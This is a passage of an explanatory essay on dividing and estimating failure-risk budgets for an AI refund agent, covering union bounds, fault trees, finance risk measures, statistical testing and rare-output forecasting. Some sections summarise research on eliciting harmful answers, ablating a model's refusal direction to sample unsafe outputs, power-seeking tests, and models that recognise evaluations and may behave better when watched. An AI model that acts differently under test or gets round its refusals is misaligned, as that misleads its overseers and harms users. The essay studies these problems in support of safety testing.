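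The agent handles each request in six steps. It reads the message, finds the order, examines the photographs, applies the returns policy, works out the amount and sends the payment. Dividing the 3 in 10,000 equally gives each step 5 in 100,000, or 50 undeserved refunds a year. (The shop could divide further, for example with separate limits for the order number and the amount in a payment instruction.)

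### The union bound

For any two failures A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term can't be negative, so the probability that at least one failure occurs is at most P(A) + P(B). Adding failures one at a time extends this to any number of them. Mathematicians call the result the union bound, or Boole's inequality. If each of the six steps fails on 5 requests in 100,000, at most 30 of those 100,000 requests can contain a failure.

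The bound holds however the failures are related. If no two steps ever fail on the same request, exactly 30 requests in 100,000 go wrong. If the steps fail independently, the figure is 29.996, so the bound is almost exact. If all six steps always fail on the same requests, only 5 go wrong, and the shop's limits on each step were stricter than necessary.

This requires every undeserved refund to involve a failure on the list. Suppose a customer claims for the same broken vase twice within a minute, and the agent pays both claims because the order record has not yet been updated. No step failed, so the loss has to come out of the reserve.

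The bound also counts failures, while the directors' limit is in dollars. If fraudsters claimed only for $2,000 laptops, 100 successful attacks would use up the yearly budget. The shop should therefore limit losses from attacks to $40,000 a year, as well as limiting successful attacks to 1 in 10,000 requests. Expected losses are easier to divide than probabilities because they add up exactly whether or not the failures are related.

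The shop also has to divide the chance of error allowed by its confidence level among the steps. If it calculates a 95% upper bound for each of the six steps, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being false, and the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%. To be 95% confident in all six bounds at once, the shop needs about 99.2% confidence in each.

### Moving allowance to where it is useful

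An equal split is easy to explain but seldom suits the work. Judging photographs is hard, for example, while the payment code may almost never fail. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) addresses this problem in chance-constrained planning, where a controller looks for the best plan that keeps the probability of breaking any constraint below a limit. The method allocates the permitted risk where it improves the plan most.

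Ayton and Levine (2016) illustrate the method in MIT course notes with a racing car whose driver accepts a 0.1% chance of leaving the track. If the driver spreads that risk evenly along the route, the car has to keep well away from the wall even at the corner. The car finishes sooner if the driver takes most of the risk at the corner, where driving close to the wall saves time, and very little on the straights.

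The algorithm starts with equal allowances and finds the best plan that respects them. It then compares each constraint's allowance with the plan's risk of violating that constraint. It takes part of the unused allowance from constraints that have some left and divides it equally among those at their limit. The algorithm plans again with the new allowances and repeats until the plan stops improving. The allowances never add up to more than the total budget, so by the union bound the total risk stays within it. Each new plan is at least as good as the previous one, because the previous plan still meets the new allowances.

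For the refund agent, the goal might be to reduce staff time, since the agent passes doubtful cases to a person. Here is one round in which each step with spare allowance loses half of the spare amount. All figures are failures per 100,000 requests.

| Step | Allowance | Actual rate | New allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Find the order | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Examine the photographs | 5 | 5 | 8.75 |
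| Apply the returns policy | 5 | 5 | 8.75 |
| Work out the amount | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Send the payment | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | 30 |

The photograph step can use its larger allowance to settle more doubtful cases without a person. The shop would then have to retest the step, because its failure rate would have changed.

Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on 237 randomly generated control problems with a 5% limit on the probability of failure. The plans' average was 3.78%, so they used most of the allowed risk. An older, more cautious method kept the probability below 0.001% but needed almost four times as much control effort. Equal splitting can be wasteful too. In a simulation in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), it left the true risk far below a 3% limit, while iterative allocation brought the risk very close to the limit.

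Ono and Williams concede that their algorithm may not reach the best possible allocation. It also needs a starting plan that meets every individual limit. If the photograph step began at 8 failures per 100,000 against an allowance of 5, the algorithm couldn't start, even if the other steps were well below their limits. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) describes a variant for such cases, which moves unused allowance to steps that are over their limits.

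The shop has a harder task than these planners, which calculated each risk from an assumed distribution of random disturbances. The shop has to estimate its failure rates from labelled requests, and a step that seems to have allowance to spare may have had few failures in testing by chance. The shop should therefore reassign only the part of a step's allowance above the upper bound on that step's failure rate. It also shouldn't reassign the allowance for attacks after a quiet month, because fraudsters may not have found a trick yet.

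### Fault trees and shared causes

So far we have assumed that any one failure is enough to cause harm, but in a system with safeguards, an error causes harm only if every check misses it. Engineers draw these combinations of failures as a fault tree, with the harm at the top and its possible causes branching below. An OR gate means that any one of the causes beneath it is enough, and an AND gate means that all must occur together.

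*Quantified Risk Budgeting*, a proposal to adapt methods from finance and engineering to AI, gives the usual rules of adding probabilities at OR gates and multiplying them at AND gates. Adding may overstate the risk but never understates it. Multiplying is correct only if the causes are independent, and it understates the risk if they tend to occur together. The proposal therefore calls for designers to verify independence, as the car industry's ISO 26262 standard requires when they split a safety requirement between components.

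Suppose two checks review the photograph step's decisions, and each misses 1% of errors. If they miss errors independently, both miss the same error with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a style of forged photograph that fools both. The shared cause makes both checks miss 0.1% of errors. Each check also misses 0.9% of errors for unrelated reasons, so both miss the same error this way with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%. In total, about 0.108% of errors get past both checks, or about 11 in 10,000.

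A modest overlap makes the pair's failure rate about 11 times what the multiplication suggested. A third check with the same weakness would barely help, reducing the rate only from 10.8 to 10 in 10,000. To do better, the shop needs a check that works differently, such as asking the courier whether the parcel was damaged.

Whether the overlap matters depends on how many errors reach the checks. If the photograph step would wrongly favour the customer on 1% of requests, a single check would let through 10 errors per 100,000 requests, twice the original allowance of 5. Two independent checks would let through 0.1. Two checks with a tenth of their misses in common would let through about 1.1, which is still within the allowance. But if the checks share half their misses or more, as two copies of one model might, the step exceeds its allowance.

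The shop can measure the overlap by giving both checks the same 10,000 known errors. It should expect about one error to get past both checks if they are independent, and about 11 if they share a tenth of their misses. It can also test the second check only on errors that got past the first. With this much overlap, the second check would miss about 11% of those, though it misses only 1% of errors overall. Multiplying the first check's 1% miss rate by that 11% gives the share of errors that get past both, whether or not the checks are independent. If the shop can't do either test, it can safely assume only that the two checks together miss no more than the better one does alone.

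### Marginal contributions in finance

Banks have a similar problem when they divide a limit on large losses among their departments. The departments' risks often partly cancel out, so a bank that adds them up will overstate its total risk.

Suppose a bank has two trading desks whose yearly results are independent, with standard deviations of $30 million and $40 million. The standard deviation measures how far results typically stray from their average. The whole bank's standard deviation is √(30² + 40²) = $50 million, less than the desks' total of $70 million. One way to measure each desk's contribution is by how much the bank's risk would fall without it. By this measure, the smaller desk contributes $10 million and the larger $20 million, which leaves $20 million of the bank's risk unassigned.

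Euler allocation is instead based on how much the total would rise if a desk grew slightly. If the smaller desk grew by 1%, the bank's standard deviation would rise by about $180,000. Multiplying by 100 gives a contribution of $18 million. The same calculation gives $32 million for the larger desk, and the two contributions add up to $50 million.

If X is the bank's total result, Xᵢ is one desk's result and ρ measures risk, the desk's contribution is the derivative of ρ(X + hXᵢ) with respect to h, at h = 0. Tasche (2007) explains in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* that these contributions add up to the total risk if the risk measure is smooth and doubles whenever every position doubles. If a desk earns more per dollar of its contribution than the bank earns per dollar of total risk, expanding it slightly will also improve the bank's overall ratio of earnings to risk.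 Tasche mentions critics who object that the method is poorly suited to large banks with decentralised risk management, or that insurers don't need to allocate capital at all.

*Quantified Risk Budgeting* recommends Euler allocation for AI, but the method is harder to apply to AI systems than to bank portfolios. It requires parts whose size can be changed slightly, such as a bank's holding of a loan, and a returns policy has no size to change. It also assumes that doubling the size of a system doubles its risk, which isn't true of failure probabilities because they can't exceed 1. The method fits better when the shop divides a limit on losses in a bad year among product departments, which can grow or shrink.

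### Value at risk and expected shortfall

A limit on bad years also requires a suitable measure of how bad a year is. Banks have long used value at risk. At the 95% level, this is the smallest amount that losses have at least a 95% chance of not exceeding.

A bank has two independent loans of $1 million, each with a 4% annual chance of defaulting and losing everything. Each loan has a 96% chance of no loss, so its value at risk at the 95% level is zero. The chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the pair's value at risk is $1 million. If a different manager reported on each loan, both could truthfully report zero, and if the bank added up their reports, it would hold no capital against a loss it should expect about once in 13 years.

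The problem can occur without a hidden link between the loans. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* shows it in two bonds that never default together. It also gets worse as the number of parts increases. If each of six departments in the shop had an independent 4% chance of a ruinous fraud this year, all six would report zero, but the chance of at least one would be about 22%.

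Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, trace the fault to the definition of value at risk as the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases. They propose using the average loss in those cases instead, which is called the expected shortfall. For one loan, the worst 5% consists of the 4% of cases with a default and another 1% with no loss, so the average is $800,000. For the pair, it consists of the 0.16% of cases in which both default and 4.84% in which only one does, so the average is $1.032 million. This is less than $1.6 million, the sum of the separate figures, so the sum is a safe limit for the pair.

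Acerbi and Tasche have a short proof that this always works. If there are 1,000 equally likely scenarios, 50 of them are the worst for the two loans together. In those 50, each loan's average loss can't exceed its average loss in its own worst 50. The combined average is therefore at most the sum of the separate ones.

According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk at the 99% level with expected shortfall at 97.5% in its market risk rules for this reason. But expected shortfall requires estimating the size of rare losses, and the shop may have seen very few of them.

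### CENTRY: budgets that change during use

All these methods divide the budget once, though the risks may shift later. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a model that keeps re-estimating how much of the budget each part of an AI system is using. The paper gives separate budgets to the system's data, hardware and model.

CENTRY has access only to the system's inputs and behavior. It predicts the next interaction, measures how surprising the actual one was, and updates its estimates of three hidden states, one for each component. It converts these estimates into risk ratings between 0 and 1. When a rating exceeds its threshold, CENTRY intervenes, for example by cutting off an unreliable data source or switching to a safer model.

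In the paper's worked example, a clinician asks an assistant about taking two medicines together. The assistant confidently replies, without citing a source, that no special monitoring is needed. CENTRY had assigned this kind of reply a probability of only 4%. It rates the data risk at 0.977, against a threshold of 0.3, and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give another confident answer. It then predicts the rating will fall to 0.02.

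Adding the three risks together is questionable because faults in two parts can jointly cause the same failure. Suppose the refund agent's data includes an outdated returns policy, and its model never checks the date of a document. Together these faults cause 2 undeserved refunds in 10,000 requests, but correcting either would prevent both refunds. If we measure each fault by the number of refunds that correcting it would prevent, each contributes 2, for a total of 4, which is more than the 2 that occur. We could assign 1 to each fault instead, but only as a convention.

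Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their sum is a working approximation and that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is responsible. Their guarantee for the whole system allows for an interaction error, ε, so total risk may exceed the sum of the budgets by that amount. The shop's reserve could cover this error, but someone would have to find out how large ε is. They also offer Euler shares as an exact way to divide the total risk, provided that it doubles when all three ratings double. This condition is odd because ratings can't exceed 1, so a rating of 0.6 can't be doubled.

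CENTRY's main safety guarantee uses the union bound, which adds up the probabilities that each component will exceed its budget at each future time step. If the sum is at most 5%, all three components stay within budget throughout with a probability of at least 95%. Over 1,000 steps, an equal split leaves each component a probability of 1 in 60,000 per step. For the guarantee to hold, CENTRY's estimates of these probabilities cannot be too low by more than that amount. If each step were one refund request, the shop would get through 1,000 steps in about nine hours. Few monitors could be shown to be this accurate, even over so short a period.

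The paper provides no evidence that CENTRY can. Banerjee and Raju assumed the probabilities in the medical example to show how the calculation works, and they report that they have not yet tested the model experimentally. They also do not show how to convert a budget for actual harm into a threshold such as 0.3. Their guarantees apply to real risk only if somebody has measured how often a component exceeds its budget while its rating looks acceptable. To measure this, the shop would need employees to check a sample of refunds and trace each undeserved one to the step that caused it. It could then use those records to update the six allowances directly, without inferring hidden states.

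## Estimating the failure rate before release

The shop has allotted 3 undeserved refunds in every 10,000 requests to ordinary errors, and it needs evidence that the agent makes no more than that. It draws 1,000 past requests at random, lets the agent decide them without paying anyone, and has senior employees judge each decision from the whole file. (The allowance for attacks needs other methods, because attackers search for failures instead of meeting them by chance.)

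In this first test, 20 of the 1,000 requests end in an undeserved refund, which is 2%, or 200 in 10,000. At that rate the shop would lose $8 million a year, 40 times its budget. The 95% lower bound on the true rate is about 1.3%, still far above what the budget allows, so luck can't explain the gap and the shop cannot release this agent.

### The rule of three

Suppose engineers improve the agent and the shop tests it on new requests, since the engineers have already seen the old ones. This time nothing fails. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

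(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a system passes every test case, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, at about three divided by the number of cases. After 1,000 cases without a failure, a developer can claim a failure rate below 30 in 10,000. To claim a rate below 3 in 10,000, the developer needs about 10,000 cases without a failure.

If k of the n cases fail, the exact binomial bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

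Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

When the failure rate is small, the 3 in the rule of three rises to about 4.74 if one case fails and to about 6.30 if two fail. The shop would therefore need about 15,800 cases with one failure and 21,000 with two.

Even a good agent can fail such a test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a third of the limit, has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 cases without a failure. It has a 53% chance of passing the longer test, which allows one failure in 15,800 cases. The shop must choose between the tests beforehand, unless it uses a sequential test designed for such decisions. If it starts with 10,000 cases and extends the test to 15,800 when exactly one fails, an agent exactly at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

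One employee would take about a year to judge 10,000 refunds at ten minutes each. Checking each of the agent's six steps against an allowed failure rate of 5 in 100,000 would take 60,000 cases without a failure, although the same cases could be used for all six steps.

### Where testing runs out

Testing software against aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would require three billion hours without a failure. This would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers. If engineers changed the software, they would have to start the testing again.

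Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered a popular remedy: having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. The reliability calculation then assumes that the versions fail independently, and at such low failure rates no feasible amount of testing can establish that either.

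Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose we know nothing about the failure rate before testing and treat every rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t / (t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and it would need a billion failure-free hours of testing to have an even chance of surviving a billion more.

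Aircraft makers instead rely heavily on rules for how developers write and check software. Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178, the main standard of this kind. This record covers only cases where software departed from its requirements. It therefore excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor as its specification required.

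### What conservative Bayesian methods add

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian inference lets them combine this knowledge with the test results. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it as results come in. But according to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and assessors can seldom justify a complete prior distribution.

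Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior from the assessor, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000". Many complete priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim the assessor wants to make.

Suppose the shop's engineers hold this 80% belief and want to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3 in 10,000. The worst prior puts the 80% exactly at 1 in 10,000, which is as bad as the belief allows. It puts the other 20% just above 3 in 10,000, where the agent breaks the limit but tests have the most trouble exposing it. If θ is the initial confidence, ε is 1 in 10,000 and b is 3 in 10,000, then after n clean cases the confidence is

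θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The Bayesian confidence reaches 95% after about 7,800 clean cases, fewer than the 10,000 that the rule of three requires. Engineers who started 90% confident would need only 3,700, but those who started at 50% would need 14,700, so the method saves work only for people with good grounds for optimism. Bayesian confidence also differs from the confidence level of the rule of three. It is the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains.

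Researchers first developed these methods for software such as nuclear protection systems, and assumed that tests would produce no failures. The 2019 paper extends them to AI systems, which do fail in use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two later developments. Bishop and colleagues link the size of a deployment to how long the evidence suggests it will run without failure, so that a small early fleet produces the evidence for a larger one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues carry over evidence from an earlier version if assessors have reason to believe the update improved it. That would help the shop whenever its vendor changes the model, but someone would have to justify believing the new model is better.

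### Counting miles

Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

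Waymo has now driven about the shorter of these distances. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This doesn't settle the question Kalra and Paddock asked, because their figure of 275 million miles is for deaths. A single death would raise that figure to about 435 million miles. Injuries are much more common, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 208 injuries over 270 million miles. An 82% reduction would leave about 37, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

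The comparison with human drivers is a more serious source of doubt. Waymo carried out the analysis itself, and the result depends on which drivers, roads and crash reports it considered comparable. Waymo also updated its software during those miles, so the average may not describe the current version. Most of the evidence came from carrying passengers, so Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that developers can't drive far enough to prove safety before release, still holds.

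### Forecasting the worst query

Language models may receive billions of queries a day, so a harmful answer that never appears in testing can occur many times in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such answers from a small test.

A language model generates text partly at random, so a query it usually refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of this the query's elicitation probability. A small test can show how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, even if the test produces no harmful answers.

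Jones and colleagues first measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores should fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. The researchers then fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

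Suppose the worst of 100 queries gets a harmful answer once in 10⁶ tries, and the worst of 1,000 queries gets one in 10⁴ tries. The tenfold increase in queries reduces the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase reduces it by a third again, to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

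The test used queries, written by a language model, that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the method forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

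Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions to test whether instructions for different jobs led a model to choose actions such as seeking power. Forecasts of how often this would happen were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

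Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and they checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. The shop could use the method to predict whether any of a million customers is likely to write a message that reliably fools the agent. But an error factor of 50 is far too large to tell whether a failure rate is above or below 3 in 10,000.

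### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Jones and colleagues mostly relied on a fixed sentence because sampling enough whole answers to find a rare one takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed with importance sampling. They sample answers from a version of the model that misbehaves often, then correct for the difference between that version and the model being evaluated.

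They make the unsafe version by changing the numbers that pass between the model's layers. They compare these numbers for harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, and partly remove it. They then weight each answer by the probability that the normal model would produce it, divided by the probability that the version they sampled from would. To estimate the normal model's risk, they average these weights over all the sampled answers, counting harmless answers as zero.

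For example, suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer half the time and the normal model gives it once in 10,000 times. Each appearance has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 250 times, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If we took 500 samples from the normal model instead, we would have a 95% chance of never seeing the answer.

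The estimate becomes erratic if the two versions differ too much, because a few answers can have very large weights. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two versions, or let the unsafe version write only the first few words. They choose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the queries.

In a test of five models on 313 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from random sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

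This comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer. These have the rarest failures, and some of the paper's most striking figures are for very rare failures. When the researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, innocent-looking changes often altered the risk by several orders of magnitude. One rewording raised the estimate for the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Ten thousand samples are enough to roughly confirm the higher estimate, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the lower one is accurate.

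Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the risk from unseen queries. If 1% of test queries exceed some risk threshold, the chance that at least one of 300 new queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Their predictions were close, but the test was fairly easy. They split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both the test set and the "unseen" set.

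The method requires access to the model's weights, so the shop couldn't use it on a rented model. The experiments covered only single exchanges, and an AI judge, which can make mistakes, decided which answers were harmful.

### Scoring the estimates

To choose between methods like these, we need a way to score their mistakes. An underestimate may lead a company to release a dangerous system, while an overestimate may delay a safe one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that the choice of score can change which method ranks best.

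If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, they score the error as

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The best possible score is zero, when the estimate equals the true value. The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the estimate is zero, whereas some older scores become infinite. The parameter α determines how heavily underestimates count. An estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high when α is 1.5, and nearly five times that penalty when α is 2.

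Parulekar and Liu compared methods for estimating how often a small language model picks a particular rare token (a word fragment) as its top choice for the next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and earlier researchers had measured them by running 4.3 billion random inputs. Methods that search for inputs producing the token often found none and so estimated zero. An older method that works on the model's internal activations avoided zero estimates but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

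Their own method also works on activations but divides a rare event into more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, copies them, varies the copies slightly and repeats. Multiplying the fractions that survive each step gives the estimate. This method was less biased than the older one. With α at 1.5, it scored better on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α at 2, the older method scored better because it tended to overestimate, and the heavier penalty applied to underestimates. An organisation should therefore decide how much worse an underestimate is before it compares methods, or it may pick the score that favours its preferred answer.

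The experiments used models with only one to four layers and inputs made of independent random tokens. Even the "true" probabilities were uncertain, because a token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu call their method a diagnostic tool and warn against treating its estimates as certified bounds.

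### RoMA and gRoMA

Levy and Perl make a bolder claim for RoMA, the test behind their certification scheme. They believe that RoMA and its extension, gRoMA, can compute a "definitive" upper bound on a system's failure rate. Levy and Katz (2021) originally designed RoMA for neural networks that classify images.

RoMA makes perhaps 1,000 slightly altered copies of one image and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label for each copy. A copy counts as a failure if that confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.6. Failures may be too rare to appear among the copies, so RoMA fits a normal curve to the recorded values and uses the area above the threshold as the failure probability. In the paper's first example, the average is 0.499 and the standard deviation is 0.059. The threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so the failure probability is about 4%.

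RoMA first tests whether the values fit a normal curve. If they don't, it transforms them and tests again, and if they still don't fit, it reports failure. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images passed without the transformation. With it, the algorithm finished on 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another.

Passing the test shows that the curve fits where there are data, but very rare failures lie far outside that range. A normal curve has about one billionth of its area more than six standard deviations above the average. Student's t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom looks almost the same, and 1,000 values drawn from it would usually pass a normality test. Yet when scaled to the same standard deviation, it has about 400 times as much area beyond six standard deviations. RoMA's estimate could therefore be one failure in a billion when the true rate was 400 in a billion.

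gRoMA extends the method from single images to whole categories, such as all pictures of ships. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, ran RoMA on 100 images per category and averaged the results. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. They are much less precise than they look, because the researchers allowed an error of 5 percentage points. The aeroplane score therefore supports a failure rate of up to about 5%.

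gRoMA's error bound also assumes a normal distribution. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution whose values lie in a known range. Each image's score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and with that range and 100 images, the inequality gives no useful guarantee that the error is within 5 percentage points. Levy and colleagues instead used a range of five standard deviations either side of the mean, which they justified by assuming normality.

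Using the full range would make the bound valid but would require a very large sample. To estimate an average to within 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(40) / (2 × 0.0001²), or about 184 million samples. By the rule of three, 30,000 cases without a failure are enough to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more because it allows for results as variable as coin flips, while the results of a system that almost never fails vary much less.

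gRoMA also includes only images that the network classifies correctly before anyone alters them. The tested network was 93.7% accurate, so it got 6.3% of ordinary images wrong, and none of those mistakes affected its scores. A refund agent that was consistently wrong about broken vases could get an excellent score in the same way.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, compared RoMA with exact calculations on networks small enough to allow them. The results differed by no more than 1%. That is good for a quick estimate, but 1% is 33 times the shop's allowance for ordinary errors. Levy and Perl report another comparison, using random typing errors. In one of its two cases, RoMA's robustness estimate was 93.94% when the true figure was 93.84%, so it underestimated the failure rate, which an upper bound must not do. The values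 in that comparison did not fit a normal curve, and Levy and Perl accept that RoMA can't support a formal certificate in such cases. They also acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

RoMA is more useful for comparing parts of a system. Levy and Katz found that random changes caused confident errors almost five times as often for cats as for trucks, which could help engineers decide where to look first.

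### When test results mislead

A valid formula still gives a false bound if the test cases differ from the requests the agent will receive. Suppose the agent fails on 20 in 10,000 furniture claims and 1 in 10,000 others. If furniture makes up 1% of the test, the expected failure rate in the test is about 1.2 in 10,000, well within the allowance. If furniture makes up 20% of requests after a January sale, the rate rises to 4.8 in 10,000. The shop can prepare for this by testing furniture separately and recalculating the total for different mixes, but only if it realises that furniture claims may fail at a different rate.

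Test cases can also be too similar. If the shop made 10,000 cases by rewording 1,000 requests in ten ways, and the agent always handled all ten versions alike, a test with no failures would count as only 1,000 cases, and the bound would be 30 in 10,000. Failures can also come in runs, for instance when the agent handles a series of requests while an order database is out of date. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for this with a second unknown alongside the failure rate, the probability that the next test fails if the last one did. If this is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average. At the same failure rate, new runs then start about a tenth as often as independent failures would, so the shop would need about 100,000 consecutive clean cases instead of 10,000.

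Grading errors matter more as the permitted failure rate gets smaller. If employees notice only half of the undeserved refunds in the sample, 10,000 apparently clean cases support a bound of 6 in 10,000. An AI grader would be cheaper, but current ones are not accurate enough to use alone. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of robots' social behaviour, an AI judge agreed with the majority of three people on about 90% of sampled items, roughly as well as the people agreed with each other. In *JFinBench* (2026), which tests models on Japanese financial exams, replacing one AI judge with another left the ranking unchanged but moved models' overall scores by up to 1.7 percentage points. That is 170 in 10,000, far larger than the bound of 6 in 10,000. If the grader and the agent use the same model, the grader may miss the very errors that the agent makes.

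The answer key may be wrong too. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models answered incorrectly. One referred to a missing figure, and the keyed answer to another was garbled. No clinician has confirmed which questions are faulty. If the shop rechecks only the cases where the agent and the answer key disagree, it will remove false alarms but never find the refunds that both wrongly approved. It also needs to recheck a random sample of the cases where they agree.

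The same agent may also give different answers to the same request. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions arranged in groups of four similar ones. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but only 85.8% of the time on average when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and similar questions. Chance would produce much of this drop, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed 88.5% of the time. Problems reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which is a bad sign for an agent that judges photographs of broken vases.

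These figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also notes that leading models had improved significantly on the test over the previous six months. Even if a model answers inconsistently, the shop can still get a fair estimate of the average failure rate by trying each of many randomly chosen requests once. But a customer who is refused can send the claim again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, ten attempts have an 18% chance of at least one success, so the shop should include repeated claims in its sample. It should also repeat a request that previously failed many times before deciding that the engineers have fixed the problem.

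Even a random sample of cases will underestimate the failure rate if the agent behaves better whenever it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that models could often tell test transcripts from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. If the refund agent recognised nine tests in ten and could fail only in the rest, 10,000 cases without a failure would provide about as much evidence as 1,000 cases it did not recognise as tests.

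The shop can make its test harder to recognise by running the agent alongside its staff for a few months. The agent would decide each request as it arrived, while an employee decided the same request separately and made the actual payment. The messages, photographs and order records would then be the same as after release. The agent might still notice that its payments never appear in the order records, so the shop would have to hide that difference too.

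## Choosing when the system should hand a case to a person

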